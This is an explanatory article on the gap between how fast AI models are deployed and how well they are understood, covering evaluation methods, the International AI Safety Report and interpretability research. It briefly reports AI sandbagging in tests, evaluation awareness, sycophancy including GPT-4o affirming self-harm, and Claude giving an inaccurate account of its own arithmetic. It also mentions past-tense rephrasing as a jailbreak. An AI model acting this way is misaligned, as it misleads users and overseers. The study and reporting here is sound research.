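# The agreement that AI systems are deployed faster than they are understood and tested

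## How AI models are made, studied and tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can hold a conversation, translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs each did one job. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public, and Anthropic, Google and Meta now compete with it. Researchers who study frontier models, people who test them and companies that sell them disagree about a great deal, but most accept that nobody understands the models' inner workings well and that the methods for testing their abilities and safety are still immature. Meanwhile, companies release new models every few weeks.

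### The recipe and the result

Programmers write each step that an ordinary program follows. The developers of a language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, instead write an architecture, an objective and a training procedure.

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations arranged in layers. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the final layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The output depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect one another. Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters.

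The training objective is to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Developers express this as a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave a probability of 0.01.

Nobody knows how to pick good parameters in advance, so training starts from random ones. An algorithm, gradient descent, then calculates for every parameter how a slight change would affect the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

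new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss)

The network makes trillions of predictions in this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares training a network to growing a tomato plant. A gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people completely understand the procedure for making a neural network, but not what it produces. They could not write the code for the procedure otherwise. But gradient descent searches for parameters that predict text well, without explaining why they do, and no person chooses any of them.

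Predicting text is the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review of research on these systems, calls it pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Developers then adjust the model in post-training. They train it on chosen examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, they also reward correct solutions. People choose the examples and rewards, but they still do not set the parameters.

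People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Many systems also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. Software that developers call scaffolding can give a model memory, a browser and other tools so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model combined with scaffolding in this way is called an AI agent.

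Performance also depends on how much computation a system uses to answer a question. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered "a sugar cube". Another first wrote out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before giving the correct answer, a coffee bean.

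### Three meanings of "we do not understand AI"

A developer can read every parameter of a finished model and record the activity of each component as the model responds to a prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this with having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet these data do not explain the model's behavior, and they do little to help predict its response to a new prompt.

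Some scientists study models from the outside, by examining their responses. Others work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. They can alter a component and watch what changes, or record the activity that one prompt causes and insert it while the model processes another. Such experiments have located where a network stores certain facts, but researchers have also switched off part of a model and found that other components took over its function.

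The sentence "we do not understand AI" can mean several things, and Bengio and colleagues support it in three senses.

Saying that an AI system is not understood can mean that nobody knows how the trained model produces a particular output. Gyges asked a chatbot for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter and got one. The request explains the poem in a loose sense, as does the training data, which contained both poems and writing about bees. But each word depended on the whole request, the words before it, a small random factor and the millions or billions of numbers in the network, and Gyges could not tell how those numbers produced the poem. Networks also spread information across many components, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

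Saying that AI systems are poorly understood can mean that nobody can foresee which abilities a training run will produce. The loss, a measure of the model's error, tends to fall fairly regularly as developers add data and computation. But developers can't tell from a lower loss whether a new model will be able to find a security flaw in software, so they train the model and then check. Researchers call capabilities emergent when they arise unexpectedly in training and would be hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

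Not understanding a model can also mean that nobody can guarantee what it will do in a new situation. For example, safeguards that hold in English sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how reliably an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, or even for how consistently it will complete a task correctly.

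One of these kinds of ignorance can exist without the others. A researcher might trace how a model produced one answer from start to finish and still not know what next year's model will be able to do. A long record of one system in one fixed use might be enough to estimate its failure rate, even if nobody could explain any of its outputs. People also disagree about the level of description at which a system counts as understood, so two experts can accept the same facts and disagree about whether a system is understood.

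### What testers try to find out

Nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its parameters, so developers have to test it. These tests, called evaluations, measure a model's capabilities, which are what it is able to do, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do by default. For example, a chatbot may be capable of spotting a mistake in a user's reasoning but still tend to agree with the user, a propensity that researchers call sycophancy. Evaluations done before users get the model are called pre-deployment testing.

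The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Developers use it to compare a model with other models, or with people, on those tasks. MMLU contains undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. By late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU and over 80% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25% on either. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but a high score may partly reflect memorisation if the questions were in the training data.

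In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, without a fixed set of questions, to learn whether someone who tries can get past the safeguards. Researchers have shown that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but failing to find one is much poorer evidence that the model is safe, because the result depends on who was on the team, how many rounds of attack they had and which tools the model could use.

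Evaluators use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has a specific skill or piece of knowledge that could do serious harm, regardless of how the model normally uses it. One such skill is finding vulnerabilities in software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The figure measures only the agent's ability, which a defender would also use to repair the vulnerabilities.

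Testing a model alone does not show how much it helps a person. To measure that, researchers run a controlled trial, or "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without, for example with ordinary internet access. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. If 30 out of 100 people succeeded with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, the uplift would be ten percentage points. In software development, some studies found that programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster on average than those without. Such trials come closest to answering the question that most worries governments, which is whether a model would help a novice do something terrible. But they require recruits, time and a realistic task that is safe to set.

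A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allows only one attempt will probably record a failure, even though an attacker who tries ten times would probably succeed.

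Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Many dangerous-capability tests are meant to rule things out. If a model fails at a necessary and fairly easy part of a harmful project, evaluators can infer that it could not complete the whole project. If it passes, they can't tell from the test whether it could.

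Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It most undermines measurements of propensity, because these are meant to show how the model behaves outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Experimenters have also observed "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in an evaluation than in other contexts.

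Someone must eventually decide whether all this evidence is good enough. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One way to seek it is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets this standard. A safety case for a homework helper might claim that pupils cannot get working instructions for a weapon from it, and support the claim with capability tests on the model, red-team attacks on the filter and a plan for monitoring. The argument would still have to overcome what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, the failure of pre-deployment results to predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Partly because of this gap, governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act before the evidence is in or wait while harm may occur.

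### How quickly new models reach users

In their February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. By 29 September, OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

Major models are also being released closer together. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) reproduced a chart, circulated on X, that gave the average time between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic as 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. Since the chart pools two companies, the average gap within one product line is longer. Anthropic released new Opus models roughly two months apart, with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

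A newly released model is not always wholly new, and testers can presumably carry over some of what they learned from a closely related one. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) described the late-September releases as mid-tier and cheaper models. Customers still switch quickly, according to figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported these figures, which put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks and showed most AI traffic going to models less than two months old. At that rate, an uplift study that took three months from recruitment to results would describe a model that had already lost most of its traffic.

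## What over 100 experts agreed on in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is the best single record of what AI experts agree they do not know. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025.

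### Who wrote the report and who checked it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts. An international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft. The writers decided which comments to adopt.

Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The countries included China but not the United States, although American organisations developed 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 by one count. American academics and companies still took part.

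The contributors disagree sharply about where AI is heading. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the senior advisers, have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, another senior adviser, is a prominent sceptic of such forecasts, and so is his colleague Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group. Eighteen companies sent reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These companies had a commercial reason to object if the writers exaggerated how little developers understand their products.

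The contributors may not all agree with every sentence. The International AI Safety Report states in a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, any supporting government, or Bengio as chair. The panel gave only technical feedback.

The disagreements recorded in the International AI Safety Report provide better evidence of consensus. Its summary notes that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy, and its conclusion notes that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become. The report records no such split over its statements that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that an evaluation gap exists. If Narayanan or the reviewers from OpenAI had rejected those claims, the report would probably have at least hedged them. However, this inference relies on the absence of recorded disagreement,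 and people who thought the whole exercise misguided presumably didn't take part.

The International AI Safety Report focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because scientific understanding is weakest there. A review of all AI, including spam filters and chess programs, would have reported fewer gaps in understanding.

### Why nobody can guarantee what a model will do

The main admissions are in section 3.1, which lists ten obstacles to managing AI risks. The first few are scientific, while some of the others concern companies and governments.

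One problem begins in training. Developers want a helpful and accurate product, but the objective they can write down, such as predicting the next word, only partly overlaps with that aim. They then add safety training, which may not carry over to every kind of input. In experiments, researchers have trained models to give false information in order to complete a task, and the behaviour persisted despite safety measures. Bengio and colleagues caution that such laboratory results may not generalise to real use.

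Researchers cannot reliably check for such problems by looking inside the model either. Interpretability methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Little had changed by November, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods up to the middle of that year. Researchers still often accept an interpretability method because its explanations seem plausible, without testing it rigorously. The review describes better evaluation of these methods, along with safety benchmarks, as the field's most pressing open problem.

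That leaves testing from the outside, and here a little arithmetic shows why a numerical guarantee is so hard to give. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model gives a certain harmful answer less than once in a million requests. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

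so the developer would need about three million tests without a single failure. A computer could run that many. The trouble is that the formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests that the model will receive. Nobody can sample next year's requests, and attackers choose theirs precisely because they are unusual. A perfect score on three million prompts would therefore say a lot about prompts of that kind and little about what an attacker might try.

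Bengio and colleagues point out that without reliable explanations or numerical assurances, it is harder to set safety standards, design human oversight and decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

### Why good test results can mislead

The evaluation gap exists partly because many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. For instance, a model may use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice test and score higher than its knowledge warrants. Dangerous abilities are also difficult to test safely, because the most direct test might require the model to carry out part of the dangerous activity, such as a step in developing a weapon.

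A benchmark can also measure something real and still be a poor guide to how people will fare with the model. Bengio and colleagues cite two studies that support this.

The first concerns friendly chatbots. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

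The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. On plain questions, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. In one example, a user who was feeling down said the Earth was flat, and a warm model sympathised and agreed.

But the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. To check whether the training process itself had raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

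Bengio and colleagues quote an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range appears in the abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and in the published version, but it is well above the average increase for plain questions. They also infer that some harms appear only during deployment. The experiment does not quite establish this, because nobody had deployed the warm models and the researchers found the extra errors with question sets that developers already use. It does show that a developer who checked only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals would have missed the extra errors.

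The second study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues write that models with strong benchmark scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions, which is a rather misleading summary. Hippocratic AI, an American company, ran the study on its own product, Polaris, a telephone agent that educates patients, follows up with them and handles administration, but makes no diagnoses. The company recruited 6,234 licensed clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, to evaluate 307,038 calls. Its own nurses reviewed the errors that the clinicians flagged, and physicians ruled on the harder cases.

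In Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the chief executive describes the calls as test calls by hired clinicians and counts 1.85 million patient calls separately. *Polaris* (2024) describes an earlier round of testing in which nurses played the patients.

The results were also more encouraging than one would guess from the summary. The share of correct medical advice rose with each version of the product:

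| Version | Correct medical advice |
|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80% |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% |

The researchers concluded that thorough testing of a system's outputs can provide strong assurance. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, goes further and credits the method with allowing more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". A review of the field, *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications*, also cites the calls as a sign that language models are becoming ready for clinical use.

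One reason to discount this optimism is that the company was testing a product it sells. Another is that its claim to have eliminated concerns about severe harm rests on a rate that went from 0.06% to 0.10% and then to 0.00%. Because that last figure is rounded to two decimal places, the true rate could be as high as one case in 20,000, which could add up over millions of calls. Still, the study suggests that the evaluation gap can shrink when a company tests one system for one purpose and pays thousands of professionals to do it. Few developers of general-purpose models could do the same for every use.

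The company's later paper, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), provides better evidence of the gap. It draws on more than 115 million live interactions with patients and 500,000 test calls, and reports failures that curated data had missed.

Even an accurate test covers only the failures its designers thought of, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. This case illustrates the evaluation gap better than either study because OpenAI had tested the model and still released it with the flaw.

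### The evidence dilemma, and why the report recommends no policy

Models change faster than researchers can study them, which creates the evidence dilemma, a choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues warn that a policy based on thin evidence may be ineffective or even harmful.

Early action can become outdated, as with rules that depend on how much computation was used to train a model. These rules made sense while more training computation was the main way to improve a model. Using more computation when a model answers now helps too, so a model below the legal threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

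Waiting for conclusive evidence is no safer than acting without it, because major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. Some companies have already had to decide without such evidence. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

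Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies, so more science alone would not supply it. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see some improvement. Capable models whose parameters anyone can download have given more researchers something to study, and several jurisdictions have started to require companies to report incidents or disclose safety information.

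Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy. They say they want governments with different values to be able to work from the same facts, which each government can interpret in its own way. In a foreword, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, accepts that there are "significant evidence gaps" and wants countries to address them alongside innovation.

### How far the agreement extends

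In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Over 100 people contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The resulting document, published in July, drew on the February findings. Bengio and Russell sat on its steering committee, and two of its three lead writers had worked on the earlier text, so it was not an independent check on those findings. But it included people from Chinese companies, none of which had been among the industry reviewers in February.

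The participants called AI evaluation an "emerging science and immature field" and judged that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They reasoned that the worst behaviour testers find may not be the worst the model can do, so evaluations tend to underestimate extreme risks. They also cited a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

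Based on these admissions, they listed work to be done, including tests that a model cannot tell apart from real use, better uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also proposed double-blind evaluations, in which outside evaluators would test a model without access to its parameters and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran.

The participants thought, however, that developers could have avoided many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

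*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary by policy specialists on the OECD's AI website, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions and among leading experts that the gap exists and needs closing promptly. The commentary presents personal views and relies mainly on the February report, so it adds little independent support. It recommends standardised evaluations, qualified examiners and testing throughout a system's life, and predicts that these will increase trust, speed up adoption and improve returns on investment.

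Surveying AI researchers could test the consensus more directly than inferring their opinions from a list of contributors. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. That is far too small a sample to represent the profession, and all of them work on making models understandable. Nine used only models simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. The main results exclude these nine because someone who can read the model does not have to check whether an explanation of it is accurate. Developers of frontier models cannot currently read their models this way.

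Experts can agree that the evaluation gap exists without agreeing on how wide or dangerous it is. The gap may be small for a telephone agent with one job and large for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Contributors to the February report disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. Someone who accepts every finding in section 3.1 may still regard poor tests as an ordinary engineering problem if they expect slow progress, or as a reason to stop if they expect AI to speed up its own development.

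## How far researchers can trace what a model computes

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company had released five months earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks such as rhyming, medical diagnosis and arithmetic. One example is the sum 36 + 59, which makes a good test case because most readers can compare the model's method with their own.

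### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to get from one prompt to one output. Its nodes stand for pieces of the computation, and its arrows show how strongly one piece influenced another.

The researchers did not use the model's neurons, the small units that do much of the work in each layer, as the nodes. They believed that a typical neuron did several unrelated jobs. Instead they trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons with different units, called features. Ideally, a feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. The training pursued two aims at once:

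loss = error in imitating the neurons' output + penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given prompt, so a person has fewer to read. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active at each token.

Replacing the neurons with this network gives a "replacement model", an imperfect copy of the original. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features missed, to make the copy's output match the original's exactly. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method does not explain the attention patterns.

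Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

These influences add up to B's total input, and B becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program keeps only the parts that matter most to the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

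The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Claude itself, or switch on a group taken from another prompt, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

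### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes that run side by side.

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

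The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. A feature's total input for *a* + *b* is one amount that depends on *a*, say *g*(*a*), plus another that depends on *b*, say *h*(*b*). Suppose that a feature could detect every sum equal to 5 directly and became active whenever its input was above zero. Its input would be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

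[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

so at least one bracket on the right would also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs first.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98, which preserved the estimate of the sum's size but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such patterns.

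Texts that aren't about arithmetic give stronger evidence that the table entry is real. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, so this again involves adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

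Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

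### Where the tracing stops

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples, such as 36 + 59, a biased sample of successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, people need a few hours to understand what a model does with a prompt of only tens of words, whereas modern models write chains of thought thousands of words long.

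Many of the failures come from attention. In one test, researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. Claude chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following a "B", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made the graph essentially useless.

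Error nodes can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. Claude refused one request, written in garbled spelling, for a program that steals passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. But people who try to get past a model's safeguards often write prompts like this one.

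A graph that looks complete can still misdescribe the model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched features off, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean the same order. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

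Outsiders can now repeat this kind of work on models whose parameters are public, using attribution-graph software that Anthropic (2025) released in May 2025. They cannot do so on Claude, because its parameters are secret.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, and why hopes fell

Early researchers tried to read networks neuron by neuron. Many neurons in image models matched a recognisable object, but one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that seems to do several unrelated jobs is called polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret, and in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so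 has to spread each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this mixing. It takes the activity of one layer, rewrites it as a much longer list of features in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from the list. If *x* is the original activity, *x̂* the rebuilt version and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on the features, a typical training objective is to minimise

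‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each feature would then stand for a single concept. The network that imitates Haiku's neurons is similar, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input.

Some researchers lowered their hopes for these tools in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than ten other organisations, had already set out the field's unsolved problems in January. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, because simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity had detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers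 built on a sparse autoencoder's features.

Features also often come out at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A broad feature can lose the cases that narrower features cover, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Using more features captures more of the model's computation but tends to make this splitting worse.

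A more basic worry is that the tools can find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. By that standard, the experiments on 36 + 59 are much stronger evidence than the feature labels, although Méloux and colleagues include even some causal analyses among the methods that can mislead.

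### The return to neurons in 2026

If people could read neurons directly, they would not need an imperfect copy of the model, and there would be no error nodes. In 2025 this looked unlikely, because Ameisen and colleagues had found that their features did substantially better than raw neurons on every measure. But in January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through the neurons.

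The boldest claim came in October. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its own classic evidence. Cammarata had helped to find that evidence and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay estimates how many jobs each neuron has in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately:

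| Share of cases | Finding |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Earlier audits had much worse results. According to Cammarata, a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts represent one concept that branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

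The 90% figure is rough. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activity counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. It is a claim about the parts of a network, which is much weaker than the claim that nothing about neural networks is mysterious.

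Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do, and another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text will rarely be about the neuron's subject.

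A harder test involved simulating a neuron's activity token by token from its description. The researchers removed the neuron and substituted the simulated activity, which repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. That figure applies only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different method. Most earlier work focused on what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the model's output. They checked their results by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds the name John for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.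 Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix religion with computer security, but its output shows that the name John connects them.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted what a neuron adds at one moment, while Cammarata estimated how many functions it has altogether. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

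Two replies on the forum LessWrong question how far these results go. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In every family of conventional models, the larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one always-active expert out of its count. With that expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

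A person spending one second on each neuron would need more than three days to look through 286,000 of them, which would cover only a single token. AI agents can read faster, and most of those neurons probably do something uninteresting. But even if every neuron were easy to read, nobody could read a large model's whole computation without a good way to summarise it.

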